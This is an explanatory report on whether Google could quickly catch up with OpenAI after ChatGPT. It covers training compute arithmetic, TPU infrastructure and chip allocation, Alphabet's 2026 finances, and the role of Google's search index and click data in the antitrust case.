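# Could a large technology company catch up with a leading AI lab within months? Google and OpenAI since 2023

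## The claim, the two companies and what counts as catching up

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and then write text of their own. They power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, put ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022. Google had already done much of the research behind it but offered the public nothing comparable. Google also ran the dominant search engine and earned vastly more money than OpenAI. Many people concluded that Google would overtake OpenAI within months because it had more chips, data and researchers.

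The same reasoning applies whenever an incumbent (a large, established company with a profitable business) tries to catch up with a frontier lab (a company that trains models at or near the best level of the day). Google in 2022 was arguably both, which makes it a favourable test of the idea, since an incumbent with no AI research of its own would have had further to go.

### Google and OpenAI up to March 2023

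Both companies' models rest on a design that came from Google. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) proposed the transformer, a type of neural network. Earlier networks for language mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. The transformer relates all the positions in a text to one another at once, through an operation called attention, so engineers can spread the work over many chips. All eight authors did the work at Google, and they published it for anyone to use. One of them, Łukasz Kaiser, is also listed in the credits for OpenAI's later model GPT-4.

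By January 2022 Google also had a chatbot. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of transformers for conversation, the largest with 137 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Google trained the largest model for about 58 days on 1,024 of its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It did not release LaMDA as a public product, partly because it feared harm to users. Most people who had heard of LaMDA by the end of 2022 knew of it because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had claimed that it was sentient, which Google denied.

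OpenAI, founded in late 2015, was much smaller than Google but had Microsoft's support. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and Fortune (2023) put its further investment in January 2023 at $10 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's Azure computing infrastructure. Any comparison of Google's resources with OpenAI's therefore has to include some of Microsoft's on OpenAI's side.

OpenAI's staff underestimated how popular ChatGPT would be. Some of them bet on how many users it would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached one million within five days, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes. Google clearly had a lot at stake. Its parent company, Alphabet, had taken in $149 billion the year before from search and its other web properties, according to Carpenter's *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*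 (2022).

Google's management responded with a "code red". Grant and Metz (2022) broke the news in the New York Times on 21 December, in *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business*, and compared the step to pulling the fire alarm. According to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, chief executive Sundar Pichai "upended" the work of several groups, and the company moved people from research, trust and safety and other departments onto new AI products until a conference in May. Pichai later disputed the label more than the effort. In March 2023 he said that others had probably sent emails with that phrase, but "did I issue a code red? No" (Search Engine Journal).

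Google gave the team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, Quartz reported, citing a Wired investigation. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a test version of Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. Pichai acknowledged that it did not match ChatGPT. He compared it to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against sports cars and added, according to The Decoder, "We clearly have more capable models."

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind ChatGPT, had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, its hardware or the amount of computing that went into it, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore had to estimate how much Google needed to spend to match GPT-4.

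### How a language model is made and measured

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next. Software compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation a little more likely. LaMDA was pre-trained on 1.56 trillion words of public web documents and dialogue. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For models of this period, pre-training took up most of it. A pre-trained model can continue a passage convincingly but does not reliably answer a question, follow an instruction or refuse a dangerous request.

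The model learns those habits in post-training, the later stages of training. OpenAI (2022) described the process in its launch post for ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It then used the reward model's scores to train the chatbot towards answers that people prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

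How much each stage of training contributes matters to a company trying to catch up quickly. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training on human feedback, so its exam performance came mainly from pre-training. For conversation, Thoppilan and colleagues found that making LaMDA larger improved the quality of its replies but left it far behind people on safety and on keeping to known sources. Extra training on examples labelled by people helped on every measure, and they collected 6,400 conversations for the quality ratings alone. More chips speed up pre-training but do much less for this later training, which needs human judgements and the kind of user feedback OpenAI hoped to get when it opened ChatGPT to everyone.

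Preparing a trained model for release can take as long as training it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it to the public. During that time, more than 50 outside experts tried to make it respond in ways it shouldn't.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. The benchmark cited most often in this report is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. The best rival results OpenAI could cite came from two versions of PaLM, a large Google model. One scored 70.7% without special preparation, and the other scored 75.2% after being tuned for the test. On published figures, Google was therefore about eleven points behind in March 2023.

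A difference of one or two points between the benchmark scores that two companies report for their own models is weak evidence that one model is better. A score depends on how the tester puts the questions, for instance on whether the model first sees five solved examples. Test material can also get into the training text, so the model may have seen the answers. OpenAI deliberately included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, in GPT-4's pre-training, and it dropped another benchmark from its results after finding that portions of it had got into the training data by accident.

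### The argument and its critics

Set out in steps, the claim about Google runs as follows:

1. The quality of a language model depends on compute, data and skilled staff.
2. Google has more of each than OpenAI.
3. Google can redirect them to language models quickly.
4. Google therefore overtakes OpenAI within months.

The boldest version of the claim in 2023 came from SemiAnalysis, a research and consulting firm that follows the chip industry. In *Google Gemini Eats The World*, published in August, Patel and Nishball (2023) called Google "The Most Compute Rich Firm In The World" and a sleeping giant that had woken up. They predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's pre-training compute fivefold before the end of the year, and saw a clear path to twentyfold by the end of 2024. This forecast is about the number of arithmetic operations. It implies better models only if quality improves at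 a steady rate with compute, and better products only if Google releases what it trains. Patel and Nishball left open whether Google had "the stomach" to release such models without blunting them or protecting its existing business.

They also told a story that fits poorly with their own forecast. Shortly before the pandemic, Google had built Meena, which by their account was briefly the best language model in the world. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, predicted in an internal memo that language models would work their way into everyday life and take up most of the world's computing. Google had the chips, the staff and the right idea in 2020, but its decision makers mostly ignored the memo and did not redirect those resources. Within months OpenAI had produced GPT-3, with more than 65 times as many parameters as Meena.

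Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since taken much the same view of 2023. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that if Google had decided to take OpenAI seriously that year, "they would have just been able to smash us," Silicon Canals reported. Altman has a stake in the matter, and *ChatGPT creator aims jab at 'lethargic' Google* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he mocked Google's search engine in February 2023. But his later remark concedes that Google had the means to beat OpenAI. He puts OpenAI's survival down to Google's slowness to use them, which he blames on its attachment to a lucrative advertising business.

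People had raised that doubt from the start. Five days after ChatGPT's launch, Carpenter wrote that Alphabet had plenty of time and money to fend off a rival, but little to gain from rushing out products that might damage trust or reduce its revenue. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (2022) excerpted the New York Times report on the code red, which cited experts who believed that Google could struggle against newer and smaller companies for the same reason. One Google executive warned colleagues that smaller organisations had "fewer concerns" about releasing such tools.

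Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, raised a more radical objection in early April 2023, when he circulated a document inside the company titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI." Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, named Sernau as the author and explained that the investor Warren Buffett uses "moat" to mean a durable advantage that keeps competitors from mounting a credible challenge. The document leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) checked that it was genuine before publishing the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, where they added that they disagreed with it.

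Sernau thought that Google and OpenAI were watching each other and overlooking competition from outside developers. In early March someone had leaked LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and outsiders began to improve it at once. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a much smaller set of changes to them, at a cost of about $100 for the popular model sizes. These changes can be stacked, so each group can build on the last group's improvements. The results Sernau listed from the following weeks included Koala, a $100 model from Berkeley whose answers people liked at least as well as ChatGPT's more than half the time. He expected small models that anyone could revise in a day to outpace giant ones that took months to retrain. He also thought secrecy would not help, because Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking what they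 knew with them.

Sernau's argument implies that Google's lead in chips and OpenAI's lead in models were worth little, but his evidence does not support so broad a conclusion. Most of the cheap models started from parameters that Meta had already paid to pre-train, and some were trained on conversations that users had copied out of ChatGPT, so the savings were in post-training. The models were also compared with ChatGPT or Bard rather than with GPT-4, which was already stronger. GPT-4 judged one of the comparisons, a method that Sernau himself called suspect. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, said a couple of months later that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions. The memo's observation about departing researchers holds up better, because it does not depend on small models winning. If researchers take methods with them when they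 leave, a follower can learn what the leader knows, but it will lose its own methods in the same way after it overtakes.

### Four meanings of catching up

People who agree on all the facts about Google and OpenAI can still disagree about whether Google caught up, because "catching up" can refer to at least four different achievements.

The easiest standard for catching up to meet is a published benchmark win, in which the follower reports a higher score than the leader on a well-known test, even if nobody outside the company has used the model. Google met this standard in December 2023, when it reported that Gemini Ultra, the largest of its new models, beat GPT-4 on 30 of 32 benchmarks. The Decoder noted that most of the margins were small.

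Released parity is a stricter standard, which requires the follower's publicly usable model to match the leader's. This is the standard that matters to a customer choosing between the two, since a company can be first in a table of scores while its customers can use only a weaker version. It is also harder to establish, because models that match on exam questions may not match in daily use. One common check is Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers. If a follower falls short of parity, its lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. For example, if Google's best model today matches a score that OpenAI first reached nine months ago, Google's lag is nine months.

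Matching a rival's number of users is another separate measure. It depends on habit, price and distribution, which is the ability to put a new product in front of people who already use a company's other products. Google could in principle match OpenAI's user numbers with a slightly worse chatbot, or have a better chatbot and still have fewer users.

The final meaning of "catching up" is taking a lead and keeping it. Meena was ahead for a few months, but nobody would now say that Google won in 2020. OpenAI declared its own "code red" in December 2025 over Google's Gemini 3, and Altman guessed that such alarms would recur once or twice a year for a long time, PC Gamer reported. The four-step argument, however, implies a lasting lead. If compute, data and staff decide the quality of a model, and Google has more of all three, Google should pass OpenAI and stay ahead, because a larger stock of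 chips does not disappear after one release. A narrow win that the rival reverses a few months later is weak support for the premises, even if it makes the headline prediction come true.

### Where the count of months begins

"Within months" also needs a starting date, and at least three are reasonable. If Google caught up with its benchmark win of December 2023, it took about nine months from GPT-4's release in March 2023, twelve from ChatGPT's launch, and about sixteen from the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022. If "months" means less than a year, the prediction was right by the first count, borderline by the second and wrong by the third.

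The fairest way to count the months depends on the question. Counting from ChatGPT's launch makes sense for judging how fast a large company reacts to a shock, since Google declared its code red within three weeks. Release dates are the right measure for customers. Counting from the end of training comes closest to measuring how far ahead OpenAI's engineers were, but only if the count also stops when the follower finishes training, not when it announces its model. Otherwise the follower's months of testing count against it and the leader's do not. The starting point can make a large difference, because the GPT-3.5 models behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, at about the time Google published its paper on LaMDA. The two companies may have been close to level in the laboratory on chatbots of that generation, and most of the gap the public saw in November 2022 came from OpenAI's decision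 to release. But when Google declared its code red, OpenAI had already been testing GPT-4 for four months, so Google's engineers were chasing a model the public had not yet seen.

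## Computing power: how chips and money become a better model, and how fast

Google could not have matched GPT-4 by the spring of 2023, however much it spent after its code red in December 2022. A developer first needs chips, and data centres with enough electricity to run them. It then makes small trial runs, pre-trains the full model, post-trains it and uses more chips to serve it to users. Extra money speeds up some of these steps but barely affects others. Google's main advantage was that it had started paying for the slowest steps about ten years earlier.

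### From an order for chips to a working model

Designing an AI chip and deploying it in large numbers generally takes about four years, according to the SemiAnalysis article *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* (Patel, Cozma and Wong, 2023). Google laid the groundwork for its own AI chips, called TPUs, in 2013 and was deploying the fifth generation by 2023. A company that started after ChatGPT's launch would have had to buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most other developers use, from Nvidia. Buying chips is much quicker than designing them, but only a handful of firms had more than 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips in August 2023, by Patel and Nishball's count.

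Buildings and power also take a long time to secure. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, identified electricity as the main limit on how fast Google could deploy TPUs. They partly blamed Google's own procedures, because signing a contract with a new data-centre supplier often took up to three years from the first talks. Google got round this by letting smaller firms lease the sites and promising to pay the rent if they could not. By July 2026 it had guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments, compared with $6.5 billion in September 2025, according to Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*.

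EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reported that Pichai said in October 2026 that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead. If that was also true earlier, Google had settled much of its 2023 capacity before ChatGPT existed. Likewise, much of its 2026 spending will go into models released in 2027 or later.

Before a full training run, engineers train much smaller models to compare designs and data mixtures, because a mistake is very expensive once thousands of chips are committed for months. Google's engineers chose the data mixture for Gemini this way (*Gemini*, 2023). More chips let a team run more trials at once, but the team still has to study one round of results before it knows what to try next.

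Post-training and safety testing depend even less on chips. Using seven times as many would not have cut OpenAI's seven months of work on the finished GPT-4 to one month. Serving depends heavily on chips, since a company with too few has to turn users away. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini in June 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity.

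### Why a full training run takes months

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple approximation:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. When the model processes a token, it performs about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for these models N counts only the parameters in use.

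The length of the run then depends on the chips:

training time = C / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed is the maximum that the manufacturer quotes. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They fall short because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Patel and colleagues give 30% as a good rule of thumb for training on Nvidia's chips.

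OpenAI has never published these figures for GPT-4, but SemiAnalysis published estimates in July 2023. It put the model at about 280 billion parameters in use per token and 13 trillion training tokens, and the hardware at about 25,000 A100 chips running at 32% to 36% utilisation. The first formula gives 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, so at 34% utilisation 25,000 of them perform about 2.65 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The run takes about 8.2 million seconds, or 95 days. The same arithmetic gives these times for larger clusters and for a run five times the size:

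| A100 chips | Run the size of GPT-4's | Run five times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 95 days | 477 days |
| 50,000 | 48 days | 238 days |
| 125,000 | 19 days | 95 days |

To train a model with five times GPT-4's compute in the same time, a company would need five times as many chips of the same kind, or faster chips.

In practice, large clusters do worse than the table suggests. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, pool their results and update the parameters before the next step can begin. A company with more chips can split each batch more finely, but then the chips spend more of their time exchanging data. It can also make the batches larger, but beyond a certain size the additional text does little to improve the update. Breakdowns also become more frequent in proportion to the number of chips.

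Developers have mostly used extra chips to train larger models, not to finish sooner. LaMDA took about 58 days on 1,024 chips, and GPT-4 took longer on roughly 25 times as many. A company can train a smaller model to finish faster. Google pre-trained Gemini Pro, the middle size of its first Gemini family, in weeks with a fraction of the resources it used for Gemini Ultra. But it needed Ultra to challenge GPT-4.

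Larger runs also bring diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) measured how a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, falls as training compute grows. Loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so five times the compute lowers the loss by about 8%, and twenty times lowers it by about 14%. These percentages do not convert directly into benchmark points, because a small drop in loss can go with a large gain on an exam. But they mean that Google could use several times as much compute as OpenAI and still end up only slightly ahead.

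### Gemini Ultra and the forecast of 2023

Patel and Nishball forecast that Google would reach five times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2023 and twenty times by the end of 2024, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP based on SemiAnalysis's own estimate for GPT-4. Google did not disclose how much compute it used for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, later estimated about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Ultra and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ratio of about 2.4. If that is right, Google passed GPT-4's compute within the year but reached only about half the forecast level. Epoch AI's estimate for Ultra is rough because it rests partly on guesses about the hardware. It also rests partly on Ultra's benchmark scores, so using it as evidence that compute produced those scores would be circular. Google has not released a figure that would show whether the 2024 forecast was right.

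The forecast may have been too high because it was based on chips that Google did not use to train Ultra. Patel and Nishball's 2023 chart of Google's growth for SemiAnalysis counted only the new TPUv5 chips and left out the TPUv4s that Google already had. Google trained Ultra, which it announced that December, on TPUv4s.

A TPUv4 pod has 4,096 chips, wired together in cubes of 64. Optical switches connect the cubes by steering light with tiny mirrors, and they can rearrange the connections in about ten seconds. Google kept a few cubes in each pod as spares so it could quickly replace a faulty one. Without such switches, one broken machine can hold up all the others. Patel and colleagues calculated that a run on 2,000 TPUs would then do useful work only half the time, even if each host machine was available 99.9% of the time.

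Ultra was too large to train on one pod, or even in one data centre. Google split the model across the chips within each pod, where connections are fastest, and gave each pod a different portion of the training data. The pods combined their results over Google's network at every step. Google's published peak speed for a TPUv4 is 275 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, a pod performs about 3.9 × 10²² operations a day, so a run of the size Epoch AI estimated would occupy 13 pods, or about 53,000 chips, for 99 days. The fivefold run in the forecast would have needed about 28 pods for the same time.

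At this scale engineers have to plan for constant failures. The usual method is to save the model to storage at intervals and return to the last saved copy when something breaks. For Gemini, Google instead kept duplicates in the machines' working memory and restarted from one that was still intact. This raised the share of time that its largest training job spent on new, useful work from 85% to 97%. A run that would need 95 days without interruptions takes 112 days at 85% and 98 days at 97%. The engineers also expected that every week or two a faulty chip would return wrong numbers without any visible sign. They made the whole system exactly repeatable so that they could replay a calculation and find the chip responsible.

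Google had developed much of this hardware and software over several generations of TPUs. A company that bought the same number of chips in 2023 would not have had that experience. Even a frontier lab with plenty of compute can struggle with pre-training. Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pre-training run for a widely released new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024.

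### The competition for Google's chips

Besides training Gemini, Google's TPUs run Search, advertising and YouTube, and Google Cloud rents them to other companies. Serving Gemini takes a large and growing share of the chips. In July 2026 Alphabet (2026) told investors that its models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute from customers connected directly, or nearly 32 trillion a day. Serving a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training takes. With a model of GPT-4's estimated size, one day of this traffic would use about four-fifths as much compute as GPT-4's entire training. The real figure for this traffic is probably much lower, because Google's cheaper Flash models are in heavy demand, but the estimate leaves out the Gemini app and Search.

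When an analyst asked in April 2026 how Google decides who gets its chips, Pichai said that it starts from what DeepMind needs to develop frontier models and then plans for Search, YouTube and Google Cloud (Alphabet, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026). He added that Cloud's revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. He gave much the same order of priority in July and October.

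Some of Google's researchers saw it differently. In May, Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported that they had to wait for chips. The Star, which carried the same story, included their complaint that they sometimes seemed to lose out to paying customers. Access to chips influenced which projects DeepMind researchers pursued and which leaders they sided with. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher outside the company, said that "every TPU has three suitors" at Google. Google answered that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute. Pichai's account and the researchers' can both be true, because he was describing how much DeepMind gets as a whole. A lab can have first claim on the company's chips while a researcher there with an untested idea still has to wait behind colleagues.

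DeepMind's priority also helps it less if Google has already promised the chips to someone else. The biggest outside customer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with both Google and OpenAI. In October 2025, Anthropic announced in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* that it planned to use up to one million TPUs. It valued the expansion at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of the chips for about $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud for about $42 billion. A later deal added 3.5 gigawatts, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*.

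*Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, argued in August 2026 that Google Cloud had won a long fight with the Gemini team over compute. It estimated that Google would sell Anthropic more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 directly, on top of the chips Anthropic rents. In the article's view, other companies with spare capacity, such as Meta, rent it out on terms that let them take it back for their own researchers, whereas Google signed long contracts with its fiercest competitors. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) forecast that Anthropic would use more TPUs than DeepMind by 2029.

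How much computing power DeepMind loses through these sales depends on what Google is short of. If Google is short of finished chips, every TPU it sells to Anthropic is one that DeepMind cannot have. If it is short of electricity, a chip that goes into someone else's data centre may be little loss to DeepMind, because Google had nowhere to plug it in. Pichai gave an explanation close to this in July, saying that when customers want TPUs as plain infrastructure, Google increasingly looks for ways to place them in other companies' buildings and keeps more of its own capacity for Gemini. But Google backs many of those outside leases with its own credit, so it could probably have secured at least some of the sites for its own models.

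The sales also bring Google economies of scale, which help pay for the next generation of chips, Pichai told investors. Google owns a stake in Anthropic that Patel and colleagues describe as non-voting and limited to 15%. Alphabet's shareholders benefit from both, even if Google's own model falls behind. Meanwhile, Google has had to rent capacity itself. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceX in the second quarter of 2026 and planned to use more outside capacity in the third.

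### Who pays

In 2023 Google could pay for its chips out of the profits from search, while OpenAI needed outside money. By 2026 Google needed outside money too. Capital spending at its parent company, Alphabet, which goes mostly on servers and data centres, rose from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash it generates minus its capital spending, turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in the company's history according to Fortune (2026).

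| 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $45.8bn | $35.7bn | $10.1bn |
| Second quarter | $39.1bn | $44.9bn | −$5.9bn |
| Third quarter | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |

Some of this squeeze comes from the chip sales. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in July that Google builds TPU systems before customers pay for them, which ties up cash. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026.

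Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June and expected capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). In the third quarter it issued $28.7 billion of debt and another $12.4 billion of shares. Its commitments had reached $1.08 trillion by then (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion that quarter, so it is not in financial trouble. But its current income can no longer pay for both its own models and the chips its customers use, and investors now have a say in how fast it expands.

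OpenAI has never had to match Alphabet's profits, because other companies have paid for much of its hardware. Microsoft was the first, and OpenAI can now draw on several of the world's richest firms. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and other partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years. That October it agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and in November it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. These are commitments over several years, and they depend on OpenAI continuing to find the money.

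Google's most durable advantage may be the price it pays for computing. Patel and colleagues estimate that running a TPUv7, the generation Google was deploying in late 2025, costs it about 44% less than running Nvidia's comparable GB200, while the TPU's peak speed is only about 10% lower. But even before OpenAI had used any TPUs, the possibility that it would switch to them had helped it save about 30% on its Nvidia chips, by Patel and colleagues' estimate. In October 2026, OpenAI said that it planned to buy TPUs as well, according to Parekh's *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (2026).

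Once rivals can buy Google's chips, Google's remaining advantage is that it gets them without paying the profit margin. Ibarra and colleagues tested how cheaply the TPUv7 serves an openly available model. In the most favourable case for the TPU, an outside buyer got about 50% more output per dollar than from Nvidia's B200, and Google at its own costs would get about 77% more. Google would therefore get about 17% more output per dollar than a competitor that buys the same chip.

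## The search index, click records and advertising data: what they add to a language model

Google sells its chips to competitors but guards its search data more closely. In 2023 this data was one of the main reasons people gave for expecting Google to overtake OpenAI. Google had spent 25 years copying the web and recording what people searched for, and it also had YouTube, Gmail and a huge collection of scanned books. How much this data helps a language model depends on whether engineers use it in pre-training, in post-training, or as a source the finished model can search while answering.

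Much of the best evidence comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that the US Department of Justice and a group of states began in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through contracts that made its search engine the default in browsers and on phones. In April and May 2025 he heard nearly 50 witnesses on remedies, and by then chatbots had become central to the case. He set out his findings in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September. Many of the witnesses had a stake in the outcome. OpenAI had reason to stress the value of Google's data because it wanted access, and Google had reason to play down that value because it wanted to keep the data to itself.

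### The search index

A search index is a stored and organised copy of web pages that a search engine can look through in a fraction of a second. Google builds its index by crawling trillions of pages, scoring them and trying to leave out spam and duplicates. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, cites Google's disclosure that the index holds more than 400 billion items. In a later commentary, the institute estimated that Google's index was at least ten times the size of the next largest.

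Google uses its crawl to pre-train Gemini. The training text includes the Google Common Corpus, a dataset drawn from a store of public pages that Google's crawler has visited in the last few months. Many other labs start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. According to an internal Google document in the court record, Common Crawl was much smaller than Google's store, with just over three billion pages in its latest release.

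The difference matters less for pre-training than it seems. Common Crawl publishes new releases regularly, so a lab can combine many of them. Developers also discard most web text because it is repetitive or worthless. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who testified for the plaintiffs, described one training set that kept only 0.14% of the open data it came from. A crawl many times larger helps only if the extra pages pass this filtering.

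The index is much more useful once the model is answering questions. A language model has no information about events after its training data ends, and Durrett testified that retraining it on newer text takes weeks or months. It also tends to be unreliable on facts that appeared only a few times in training. Developers reduce both problems with grounding, which means giving the model outside information to base its answer on. The chatbot turns the user's question into a search query, and the model uses the pages the search engine returns to write an answer, often with links. This requires no change to the model's parameters, so Google could apply its index to a new chatbot far sooner than it could train a better model.

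Google grounds Gemini with FastSearch, a system that returns a short ranked list of results. It is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are worse. Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, confirmed in testimony published by the US Department of Justice that the Gemini app relies on only a subset of Google's search ranking. The Tech Policy Press article *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay for Search Defaults* takes FastSearch as a sign that a chatbot may need only a smaller set of high-quality websites. But a system that retrieves only a few documents per question may still need a very large index to find the right ones.

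How large an index a chatbot needs depends mostly on how often people ask about unusual things. Witnesses described an "80–20 problem", in which a new company can fairly quickly build an index that answers about 80% of queries, but the remaining 20% depend on obscure pages that it may not know exist. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, said OpenAI aimed to serve 80% of its search traffic from its own index but had not yet done so. He believed slightly more than half of what people wanted to do in ChatGPT relied on such rare queries. For comparison, a study of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, found that at least 38.7% of its desktop searches were for queries entered fewer than 100 times in a year.

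OpenAI asked Google for a partnership to ground its models in search results, and Google declined. Google sells grounding to other companies through its cloud business, and it agreed to supply search results to Meta. Cloud customers receive information from the results but not the ranked list. They also don't get some material that the Gemini app can use, including parts of the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of five billion people, places and things and the connections between them.

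Fortune's *The Google antitrust ruling gives its AI rivals one big reason to cheer* (2025) describes several substitutes for companies that cannot get Google's results. They can use Bing, although it has only about 4% of the search market and does less well on uncommon queries. Many have paid SerpApi, a company that runs Google searches and copies the results. SerpApi used to list OpenAI as a customer. Others are spending millions of dollars on their own indexes. Turley said that quality problems with outside search providers had pushed OpenAI to do this.

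Building a search index takes longer than Google took to respond to GPT-4. Brave, a small browser company, needed about two years before its search engine could answer every query from its own index. Turley said that a high-quality index would take several years to build, and that he would rethink OpenAI's strategy if the company could not stand on its own within five. OpenAI therefore expects to need years to catch up in search. Cost is less of an obstacle. Perplexity, which makes an AI search service, built its index for $10 million, and a company executive testified that the index was nearing the size at which expanding it further might help only "somewhat".

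### What publishers can withhold

Publishers can use a setting called Google Extended to keep their text out of the training of Google's foundation models and to stop the Gemini app from using it for grounding. But the setting does not cover models that Google's search division trains for its own use, or AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results. The US Department of Justice argued in *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) that a publisher who wanted to avoid these uses too would have to give up all its traffic from Google Search.

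When a government lawyer asked Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, whether the search division could train Gemini on material that publishers had opted out of, he answered "Correct — for use in search", Futurism reported. The lawyer also produced an internal document from August 2024 showing that Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens by filtering out the text of publishers who had opted out, according to Deccan Herald's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*.

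The 160 billion tokens are only about 1% of the 13 trillion that SemiAnalysis estimated for GPT-4's training, so the document probably describes a particular collection rather than everything Google trains on. Futurism concluded that Google was still using the 80 billion tokens for training outside DeepMind, but Collins confirmed only that the search division was able to do so.

OpenAI and other labs also need publishers' permission if they respect requests not to crawl, but they have less to offer in return. A publisher that blocks Google's search crawler can disappear from the results that bring it readers, while blocking an AI company's crawler usually loses it little traffic. Turley testified that Google could reach some content that OpenAI could not. Reid said it was not very common for publishers to allow Google's crawler and block others. The judge found some support for the claim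 that Google had broader access, but little evidence of how often this happened.

Copyright law may limit what either company can use. Google pays for some kinds of access to content, but Press Gazette quoted a Google representative as saying, "We don't believe that we need a licence to train".

### Records of what people click

Interaction data records what people searched for, which results they clicked and what they did next. If someone opens a page and returns to the results within seconds, the page probably did not help. Billions of these records together show which page satisfies most people who ask a given question. Google stores 13 months of them in a system called Glue. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much.

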